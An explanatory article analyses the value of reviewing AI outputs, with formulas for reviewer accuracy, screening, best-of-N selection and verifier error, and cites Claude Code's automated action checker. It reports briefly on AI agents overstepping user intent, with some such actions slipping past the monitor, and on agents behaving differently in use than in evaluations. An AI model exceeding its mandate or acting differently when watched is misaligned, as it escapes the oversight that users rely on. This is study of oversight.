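# The value of reviewing many AI outputs, and how reviewer accuracy and the power to act limit it

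## What it means to review AI outputs

Reviewing AI outputs means judging an AI system's work piece by piece while people are using the system. A programmer does this when she reads an AI assistant's code change and decides whether to accept it. In some coding tools, a second AI model also checks a command before the first one runs it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running such tools, cites a press report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 code changes a week, with people still checking them. The book adds that this figure doesn't show how closely the reviewers read, how many defects they miss, or whether their check ever changed a verdict.

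Breadth, accuracy and the ability to act each limit the value of reviewing AI outputs. Breadth is the number of outputs that the review covers, and a defect in an output that nobody checks goes through. A wrong verdict either lets a defect pass or holds up good work. Even a correct verdict prevents harm only as far as someone can change what happens next, an ability that some authors call actionability or causal power.

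### Outputs, reviewers, overseers and verdicts

An *output* is one unit of an AI system's work that a reviewer can judge separately, such as an answer, a code change or a single action. The European Union's AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement in AI, also include outputs that trigger actions, and they think the stakes for these are if anything higher. Someone has to decide where one output ends and the next begins. For example, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, the automated checker in its coding assistant Claude Code treats a chain of commands as one action so that it does not overlook a dangerous step chained to a harmless one.

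The *reviewer* is the person or automated checker that judges the output, and the *verdict* is the judgement. A *flag* is a verdict that the output is defective. The *overseer* is the person or body responsible for the system, who uses the verdicts and may also produce them. A programmer working alone is both reviewer and overseer, but in a company the two are usually separate. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a lender whose AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions on its own) proposes to freeze accounts or send them to debt collection, while an employee reviews about three hundred proposals a day. The employee is the reviewer and the lender is the overseer. Darapaneni and colleagues consider the lender still responsible for a wrongly frozen account after the employee has approved the freeze, though they concede that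 no court has yet divided responsibility in such a case.

An automated reviewer can make the final decision or only a preliminary one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using automated monitoring to direct scarce human attention to the cases that need it, with a named person making the final decision. Claude Code's checker blocks commands based on its own verdict.

Review is also narrower than oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when the risks call for it. Review is part of the monitoring. Whether the overseer then intervenes depends on what they know, what they are allowed to do and what they have time to do.

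### How review differs from testing and from redoing the work

A reviewer judges what an AI system did on a real task. Before release, developers test the system on cases they choose, to predict how it will behave. Those predictions can be wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites evidence that agents behave differently in use than in evaluations, and notes that automated safety tests cover only the scenarios they include. Reviewers can use tests too. For example, a developer who runs a test suite on a code change before accepting it is reviewing that change.

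Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before handing over a task, planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result afterwards. They talked most about the review and said they rarely watched the agent. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

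Reviewing an output also differs from redoing the task. If checking an output took as much labour as producing it, the AI system would save nothing. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that attaches a justification, source extracts and the relevant policy clauses to each AI-generated result, so that a reviewer can verify the claims without repeating the whole assessment. But the tool also requires reviewers to write their own assessment before they see the AI system's, so that they don't rely on it. This gives the overseer an independent second opinion but loses much of the labour saving.

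Checking can also be slow. One developer in the interviews spent a good while working out how an agent's code worked in order to change something as small as a font size. Another complained that he had to review the code again every time the agent fixed a mistake, since it might have changed other things too.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

In an invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are defective and 9,800 are good. The defective share, 2%, is the *base rate*, *b*. A reviewer checks all the outputs and flags 90% of the defective ones (the reviewer's *sensitivity*, *t*) and 5% of the good ones (the *false-alarm rate*, *f*). Instead of *f*, many papers give *specificity*, which is 1 − *f*, here 95%.

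| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The reviewer raises 670 flags, of which 180 are right and 490 are wrong. *Precision* is the share of verdicts of one kind that are right, so the precision of the flags is 180/670, or 27%. It is low even though the reviewer catches 90% of defects, because good outputs outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1. The reviewer wrongly flags only 5% of the good outputs, but that is still more outputs than all the defects caught. The precision of the "pass" verdicts is 9,310/9,330, or about 99.8%.

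For flags in general,

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision in this formula depends on the base rate as well as the reviewer's two rates, so it can change even when those two rates don't. With the same *t* and *f*, precision is 82% at a base rate of 20% and 3.5% at a base rate of 0.2%. An overseer who lowers the base rate by improving the AI system will therefore see a larger share of the flags turn out false.

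The share of all verdicts that are right is a poor measure of a reviewer. The reviewer in the example is right 9,490 times in 10,000, or 94.9%. A reviewer who passed every output without reading it would be right 98% of the time but catch none of the bad outputs.

Calculating the value of review requires both counts and a loss for each thing counted. In the example, the loss is 100 for a defect that gets through, 10 for a good output that is blocked, and 0.5 for each review.

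Measurements of real reviewers use the same quantities, sometimes under other names. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate for Claude Code's checker, which is the false-alarm rate, and a false-negative rate, which is 1 − *t*. The checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. In a separate set of 52 real actions in which the assistant had overstepped what the user wanted, it let 17% through, a sensitivity of 83%. Precision also depends on how common dangerous actions are. At these rates, about two in three blocks would be correct if one action in a hundred were dangerous, but only about one in six if one in a thousand were.

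### Three uses of verdicts

An overseer who *screens* judges each output and then passes or blocks it. An everyday example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated checker replaces the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker blocks an action that looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the assistant then usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Screening catches defects only in the outputs it covers, so if the reviewer in the running example checked a random half of the 10,000 outputs, it would catch about 90 defects instead of 180. Screening does not have to cover everything, though. Anthropic lets the assistant read files and edit them inside the project without a check, and keeps the checker for actions that could do real damage.

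Screening has to keep pace with production. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

In *selection*, the outputs are alternative attempts at one task, and the reviewer picks the best. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for five versions of a job application letter and send one. A coding tool can do the same with several candidate fixes for one bug, using a *verifier*, a reviewer, usually automated, that accepts or rejects candidate answers to a single task. In selection, breadth means more candidates. Only one is used, so a sixth letter helps only if it is better than the first five and the person choosing can tell. Each additional candidate tends to help less than the one before.

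*Estimation* uses verdicts to infer how good the system is, without necessarily changing any output. A firm with a customer-service chatbot might have a second language model grade a sample of last month's conversations and report the share that went well. Reviewing more outputs reduces the estimate's random error, and a modest sample can be enough, but it doesn't correct the reviewer's own errors. In the running example, the reviewer flags 6.7% of the outputs, so an overseer who took that as the defect rate would overestimate it more than threefold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which a language model grading other models' answers marks every answer correct and so reports a perfect score however poor the answers are.

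The error can also make the system look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge used in production to monitor conversational agents that carry out transactions. The judge's sensitivity was roughly 0.2, but the study measured this by defect pattern rather than by turn, so it is only a rough guide to the share of bad turns the judge missed. With a judge that weak, a flag rate close to zero is almost no evidence of the true rate.

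### Where the human overseer stands

A person overseeing an AI system is usually said to be *in the loop* if they approve each action, *on the loop* if they watch and can step in, and *over the loop* if they see only aggregate results. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI used the first two terms and called a third approach "human-in-command".

Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process yields no output without that person's contribution. Claude Code puts its user in this position when it waits for approval to run a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic, which suspects that many click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show that they do, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 2% were bad. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits, so they do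 push back on some things, though a plan may just contain more to disagree with.

When a person is on the loop, the system acts by default, and the person can stop it, alter what it does or overrule it. Baum and Laux place the boundary between two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At the first step, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the human falls asleep, the computer acts only at the second step.

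A person over the loop sets the system's objectives and looks at totals. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a designer who watches a model's performance across many tasks and eventually retrains it. In the running example, someone in the loop would face 10,000 decisions, someone on the loop might look at the 670 flags, and someone over the loop might see only the flag rate, 6.7%.

Reviewers tend to fail in different ways depending on their position. Darapaneni and colleagues expect approvers to rubber-stamp outputs when the volume is high, watchers to lose vigilance, and those who see only aggregates to learn late that an individual was harmed.

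Authors disagree on the labels. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data as all being in the loop. Baum and Laux describe someone who reads the logs once a week as on the loop, because that person can still correct the system's later behaviour. For them, delay matters less than whether the person can intervene before an output takes effect, so a clerk who checks the day's decisions in one batch before release is in the same position as someone watching live. They reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who have a real capacity to intervene, as does *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). Under that definition, approving every action is not in itself oversight, although the same person may do both.

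A reviewer's position depends on the task rather than the person. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver to confirm each lane change, sets its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver can only adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. A Claude Code user's position can change within one session. In auto mode the assistant keeps working and the user can interrupt, but after three actions in a row are blocked, it goes back to requiring the user's approval.

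## What one verdict is worth

A verdict is worth what the overseer gains by deciding with it instead of without it. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard calculated it for a construction company bidding on a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. He asked how much the company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The most it should pay is the expected profit from bidding with that knowledge, minus the expected profit from the best bid it could make without it.

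Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, write the same difference as

IV(*V*) = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

Here *R*(*V*) is the expected payoff of someone who sees the signal *V* and makes the best use of it, and *R*(∅) is the expected payoff of the best single action chosen without any signal. In their example, getting wet without an umbrella lowers the payoff by 100 and carrying one on a dry day lowers it by 50, so you should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and a forecast can tell days with a 5% chance of rain from days with a 30% chance. The forecast is informative, but it is worth nothing to you because you would leave the umbrella at home either way.

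A verdict that could never change the overseer's decision is likewise worth nothing, however accurate it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decision-maker can always ignore a signal, so a verdict's value can't fall below zero if the overseer uses it well. But reviewing takes resources, and an overseer who misuses verdicts can end up worse off than without them.

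### Screening one output

Without a reviewer, the overseer in the running example can either pass everything or block everything. Passing everything loses 2.00 per output on average (2% × 100), and blocking everything loses 9.80 (98% × 10). The overseer should therefore pass everything, and a reviewer has to bring the average loss below 2.00 to be an improvement.

Assume that the overseer blocks every output the reviewer flags. The reviewer flags a share *bt* of all outputs correctly, and each of these flags saves *L*, the cost of a defect that gets through. The reviewer also flags a share (1 − *b*)*f* wrongly, and each of these costs *K*, the cost of blocking a good output. With *c* for the cost of a review, the value per output is

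*btL* − (1 − *b*)*fK* − *c*.

The ordinary reviewer's verdict is worth 1.80 − 0.49 − 0.50 = 0.81 per output, or 8,100 for all 10,000. A free and perfect verdict would be worth 2.00 per output, or 20,000. Of the 1.19 difference, the cost of reviewing accounts for 0.50, false alarms for 0.49 and missed defects for 0.20. The overseer would therefore gain more from eliminating false alarms than from catching the last 10% of defects. These values hold only if someone acts on each flag in time.

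The review saves 8,100 because a missed defect costs ten times as much as a false alarm, even though the ordinary reviewer is right less often than someone who passes everything. It would count as harmful if judged only by how often decisions are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use that test in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, where they say that a human and an AI system achieve synergy if their joint decisions are right more often than either's alone.

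The formula also assumes that, without a reviewer, the overseer would pass everything. At a base rate of 20%, passing everything would lose 20 per output and blocking everything only 8, so the overseer should block everything. The reviewer then helps by letting good outputs through. The ordinary reviewer reduces the loss from 8 to 2.4, a gain of 5.1 after the cost of the review, compared with the 17.1 the formula would have given.

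### When a flag is worth acting on

Blocking the flagged outputs makes sense if it saves more than it costs, that is, if *btL* is greater than (1 − *b*)*fK*. Rearranged, the condition is

*t*/*f* > (1 − *b*)*K* / (*bL*).

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to flag a defective output than a good one. The right side depends on the outputs and the losses, and in the example it is 9.8/2, or 4.9. For the ordinary reviewer, the left side is 90/5, or 18, well above 4.9.

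Equivalently, a flag is worth acting on if its precision, the chance that it is right, exceeds *K*/(*K* + *L*), here 9.1%, so the overseer should act even on flags that are wrong nine times out of ten. Byun and Wilder (2026) use a similar rule in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, where a project that pays 1 on success is worth funding if the probability of success is at least as high as the cost.

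A weaker reviewer might flag 14% of defects and 3% of good outputs, a ratio of 4.7. In 10,000 outputs, that means flagging 28 defective ones and 294 good ones. Blocking all 322 would save 2,800 and lose 2,940. The overseer is better off ignoring the flags, so this reviewer's verdicts are worth nothing, even though they are right 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reviewer's.

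Before subtracting the cost of review, the ordinary reviewer would be at least as valuable as the weak one to any overseer, whatever the base rate and losses. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one source of evidence more informative than another if it lets a statistician do at least as well whatever the decision and the losses. He also proved that when there are only two possible truths, such as "defective" and "good", this holds exactly when someone could imitate the weaker source by adding random noise to the stronger one. QuantEcon's online lecture notes, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, give the same equivalence. An overseer could imitate the weak reviewer by randomly discarding about 85% of the ordinary reviewer's flags and randomly flagging about 2.4% of the outputs that reviewer passed.

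Other pairs of reviewers can't be ranked this way. For yes-or-no verdicts, one reviewer is more informative than another only if their flags are at least as strong evidence of a defect and their passes are at least as strong evidence of a good output. A cautious reviewer might flag only 50% of defects but also only 1% of good outputs. Their flags are stronger evidence than the ordinary reviewer's, but their passes are weaker. Before the cost of reviewing, if 2% of outputs are defective, the cautious reviewer is worth 0.90 per output and the ordinary one 1.31. If 0.5% are defective, the cautious reviewer is worth 0.15 and the ordinary one nothing, so an overseer can't choose between them on accuracy scores alone.

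These calculations assume that the overseer knows *t* and *f*. Suppose they know that a reviewer catches 90% of defects, but only that the false-alarm rate is between 5% and 20%. The ratio could then be as low as 4.5, so they can't be sure that acting on the flags will help. Byun and Wilder prove a more general result for people who receive AI predictions. Any information in the predictions that is new to a person can improve their decision if they know exactly how good the predictions are, but far fewer predictions are guaranteed to help when their quality is uncertain.

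### When defects become rarer

Improving the AI system lowers the base rate, which raises the ratio a reviewer needs. The table keeps everything else in the running example the same.

| Base rate | *t*/*f* needed | Value of a free, perfect verdict | Value of the ordinary reviewer, after cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.9 | 5.00 | 3.53 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.5% | 19.9 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
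| 0.2% | 49.9 | 0.20 | −0.50 |

The ordinary reviewer stops being worth the cost at a base rate of about 1.1%. Below about 0.55%, the overseer should ignore the flags even if the reviews are free. At 0.5%, a perfect reviewer would save only as much as the review costs. But rarity matters less if the remaining defects are worse. At a base rate of 0.2% and a loss of 1,000 per defect, the ratio needed is again about 5.

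The table also assumes that the reviewer stays equally good as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that verifying very accurate output can therefore become more expensive. It cites Bastani and Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI system gets more accurate. If so, the reviewer's ratio may well fall as the needed ratio rises.

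One remedy is to combine verdicts. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. With the losses from the running example, an overseer should act only when the chance is above 9.1%, and so should ignore a single flag but act on two. Either reviewer alone is therefore worth nothing, but together they save about half of what a perfect verdict would, before subtracting the resources spent on reviewing.

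A warning before the review can also help. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a free warning that arrives before a person starts work, so they can work only on the cases it marks. A weak warning doesn't change which way of working is best, but if the warning is informative enough, selective review becomes the best choice.

In the running example, suppose a free check marks 80% of defective outputs and 10% of good ones, and the reviewer looks only at the 1,140 marked outputs. If the reviewer is as accurate on them as on the rest, the review is worth 13,340, compared with 8,100 for reviewing everything. Most of the gain comes from skipping the other 8,860 reviews, and the reviewer also raises far fewer false alarms. If the check marked only 20% of defects, selective review would be worth 2,600, so the overseer should keep reviewing everything.

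### Reviewers who always agree and outputs that do no harm

A reviewer who passes every output has zero sensitivity and a zero false-alarm rate. They cost 0.50 per output and save nothing. A reviewer who flags 5% of outputs at random is no more useful, because they are as likely to flag a good output as a defective one, so the ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate is 1.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build, defend and test software, proposes a way to spot the first kind. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This test is too strict over a short period. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would still pass 50 in a row about 36% of the time. They would pass 200 in a row less than 2% of the time.

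The paper also recommends planting known faults among the outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches. This is a better test than another of the paper's suggestions, comparing the number of overrides with the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who flagged 2% of outputs at random would match the error rate and still catch almost none of the planted faults.

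Accurate verdicts can be worthless too if the defects do little damage, as when a reviewer finds every misplaced comma in notes that nobody will read again. Even a perfect verdict is worth at most *bL* per output. At a base rate of 2% and a review cost of 0.50, a perfect reviewer is therefore worth paying only if a defect costs more than 25, and the ordinary reviewer only if it costs more than 55. Anthropic's decision to let Claude Code read files without a check makes sense on these grounds if reading a file rarely does harm.

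### What the reviewer knows that the AI did not use

A careful reviewer may still add nothing if they know only what the AI system has already taken into account. If the system summarises a contract and the reviewer reads the contract in the same way, the reviewer will make the same mistakes and pass every defective summary, so their sensitivity is zero, the same as if they hadn't read it at all.

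Guo and colleagues call the extra value of a signal *V* over an existing decision *D* its *agent-complementary information value*:

ACIV(*V*; *D*) = *R*(*D* and *V* together) − *R*(*D*).

For review, *D* is the AI system's decision and *V* is what the reviewer contributes. The value of *V* is high if the overseer could do much better with both *D* and *V* than with *D* alone. The definition also covers the reverse, where *D* is a person's decision and *V* is an AI prediction, and most of the experiments are about this case.

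In one of them, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate. One used only information that people could interpret, such as the year of construction, while the other also used two features with deliberately obscure labels. By the researchers' calculation, the second model offered about 1.8 times as much complementary information. It reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, slightly more than the first model's 5.96. When the display also highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.94 points with the second model and 5.31 with the first. The experiment shows that such information can help and that people may need help to find it. It doesn't show how often such information exists in practice, because the researchers designed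 the models to differ in this way.

Two analyses of existing data are closer to practice. For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of each of five AI models, and that each model added information to the reports. For deepfake videos, an AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information relevant to the decision, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained.

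A reviewer who has only the same material as the AI system can still be useful if the system overlooked part of it. ACIV compares the reviewer's contribution with the system's decision, which may not reflect everything the system was given. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to pick out points in a text that an earlier recommendation had missed. Another language model then predicted whether scientific papers had been accepted. It was right 76.6% of the time when it had the paper and the human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had a list of the missed points, although the list came entirely from those reviews.

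In the same study, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and the researchers scored them against the majority view of a larger pool of raters. Everyone saw a recommendation based on one group's ratings. They were right 49.8% of the time with only the recommendation, and 60.9% of the time when they also saw the missed points. Showing them a stronger model's prediction instead of the missed points didn't help (48.2%), even though the prediction contained more information. An overseer may likewise find a verdict of "defective" or "good" less useful than the reason for it, at least if the overseer has to weigh the verdict against something else.

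Amin and colleagues distinguish between the value a second source could add and the value people lose by misusing it. In their model, a human and an AI system each draw clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI system's clues that the human already has. An AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may help a novice a lot but the expert hardly at all. If the expert also mistakes the AI system's agreement for independent confirmation, its advice can make the expert's decisions worse. Applied to review, the model implies that a reviewer of a given skill adds less as the AI system learns more.

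How much a reviewer can add depends on which kinds of problem the AI system gets wrong, as well as how many. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* keeps an AI system's accuracy at 80% but changes some of the kinds of problem it gets wrong. The person's knowledge stays the same, but how much it adds can change. An overseer who switches to a model with the same benchmark score may therefore need to check again whether the reviewers catch its mistakes.

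Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions and found that the two tended to be wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this correlation but didn't reliably remove it. When errors overlap like this, someone unsure of the model's quality can count on a benefit only if the model is good enough, and their own judgement poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

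Campagner and colleagues emphasise cases in which the human is right and the AI system is wrong. Following the psychologist Paul Meehl, they call these "broken leg" cases, as when a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema and only the human knows that the person has just broken a leg. A human reviewer can improve on an AI system's accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found signs of what they call a "dominance trap", in which an AI system's much greater accuracy could discourage clinicians from correcting it.

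## Choosing the best of many outputs

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of *N* candidates for a task is right. *Verified success* is the probability that the candidate an overseer selects is right, which also depends on the verifier.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed 10,000 attempts by the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems, but submitting the model's most common answer succeeded only about 43% of the time.

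### The success formula and its ceiling

Iyengar derives a formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is right, *τ* the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and *φ* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The chance that the verifier accepts any given candidate is then

*s* = *τp* + *φ*(1 − *p*).

If the overseer submits one of the accepted candidates at random, and nothing when there are none,

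verified success = (*τp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The verifier rejects any given candidate with probability 1 − *s* and all *N* with probability (1 − *s*)ᴺ, so the right-hand bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one. The fraction *τp*/*s* is the share of accepted candidates that are right. The two can be multiplied because the candidates are independent, so an accepted candidate is no more likely to be right when the verifier has accepted others too. Iyengar's proof treats the candidates as arriving in random order, so taking the first accepted one is the same as picking an accepted one at random.

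Accepting an output here means not flagging it. A reviewer who flags 5% of good outputs and 90% of defects accepts 95% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, so *τ* is 1 − *f* and *φ* is 1 − *t*. In papers on selection, a "false positive" is therefore a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which in screening is a missed defect.

Suppose that *p* = 0.4, *τ* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.2. Then *s* is 0.48, and 75% of accepted candidates are right.

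| Candidates | Coverage | Right one submitted | Wrong one submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 5 | 92% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 10 | 99% | 75% | 25% | 0.1% |

Verified success can't rise above 75%, however many candidates there are, because only 75% of the candidates the verifier accepts are right. Extra candidates only reduce the chance that the overseer has nothing to submit. Halving the false-acceptance rate *φ* to 0.1 would raise the ceiling to 86%, while accepting every right candidate would raise it only to 77%. Rechecking with the same verifier doesn't reliably reduce *φ*, because the verifier tends to repeat its mistakes.

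With a single candidate, the verifier in this example lowers success from 40% to 36%, because it rejects some right answers when there is no other attempt to fall back on. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. When the agent made one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from an AI verifier reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing verifier settings used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

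Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so we have to apply the formula to each task and average the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in the mathematics set 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Iyengar tested how well the formula predicts success with many more attempts than were used to fit it. With up to 8,192 attempts per task and a simulated verifier, its average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a standard curve that keeps rising. With real software tests as the verifier, the errors were much closer, at 2.1 and 2.8 points. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which is false if a model keeps producing near-copies of one answer.

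### What a wrong acceptance costs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect verifier limits the gains from repeated attempts. They tested models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks that add many hidden tests to the basic tests of earlier versions. They used the basic tests as the verifier and the full set of tests to determine whether a solution was correct. Models wrote at least 200 solutions per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

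Among solutions that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong than those from stronger models. For some weak models, the solutions that passed were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so these models can't match GPT-4o by making more attempts. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed were right.

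Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for accepting wrong solutions. A correct solution earned 1, a wrong one carried a penalty of between 0 and 8, and submitting nothing earned 0. They treated computing as free. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

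A limit like this can't arise in the example with the table, where the overseer submits three right answers for every wrong one at any *N*. If a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a right one does good, more attempts are always better. If it does more harm than that, the overseer should submit nothing. The best number of attempts is between zero and unlimited only when some tasks are harder than others. The overseer then soon accepts an answer to most of the easy tasks, and the tasks that still need attempts are mostly hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

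Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Attempts are right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted solution is right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. After two rejections, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard. If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the overseer should stop there, because a third attempt would on average do more harm than good.

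Code Llama and Cohere's Command models were exceptions. The share of their accepted solutions that were wrong rose only slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when a wrong solution did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the slow rise. Their "five or fewer" also depends on how much harm a wrong solution does, which they don't know for any actual use.

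*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found that they were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models that rechecked the answers underestimated how many were wrong. An overseer who sees only the accepted answer would therefore benefit from asking how many attempts came before it.

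If the overseer is going to pick an accepted candidate at random, generating more candidates after the verifier accepts one doesn't help. Iyengar simulated stopping at the first accepted candidate on programming contest problems, using measured error rates, and found that it used 5–25% less of the budget for about the same success.

### Stronger models and the same tests

Iyengar repeated part of the 2024 analysis as part of a larger study of public data covering seven benchmarks and 26 models. For 17 models on HumanEval+, the share of wrong solutions that passed the basic tests rose with the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97), from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The correlation was nearly the same for ten models on MBPP+, and three models on the contest problems came out in the same order.

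Iyengar presents this as a replication, although Stroebl and colleagues found that *weaker* models had more trouble with wrong solutions that pass. The two findings are compatible because the papers divide by different totals. Iyengar measures *φ*, the share of wrong solutions that pass. Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 charts show the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong solutions there are. Suppose the tests accept every right solution. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has a *φ* of 1.5%, 12% of its passing solutions would be wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and has a *φ* of 31%, only 3% would be. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, presumably because they are subtler, but it makes far fewer of them.

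Iyengar revises the finding for verifiers that give a score. Nineteen *reward models* (models trained to score answers) rated answers to mathematics problems by a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate pass mark for each version, so that 90% of its right answers passed. The difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 still passing more of the larger model's wrong answers. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. An overseer can correct for this by changing the pass mark, but a set of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark. In either case, the overseer needs to estimate the verifier's error rates again after switching to a stronger model.

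### Picking the highest score

If the verifier gives scores, the overseer can submit the candidate with the highest one, a method called *best-of-N*. Suppose that quality and score both follow normal distributions with a correlation of *r*. The expected gain over a random candidate, in standard deviations of quality, is then

gain = *r* × (expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws).

The expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the gains are 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, and so does doubling the correlation. A scorer with a correlation of 0.8 does almost as well with 10 candidates (1.23) as one with a correlation of 0.4 does with 1,000 (1.30). When a scorer with a correlation of 0.5 chooses among five job application letters, adding a sixth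 raises the gain by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

The highest score also tends to overstate its candidate's quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the size of the effect when the score equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the share of the top score's lead that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. This equals *r*², the square of the correlation between score and quality, so with a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. The top-scoring candidate may still be the best choice available,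 but the overseer shouldn't report its score as an estimate of its quality.

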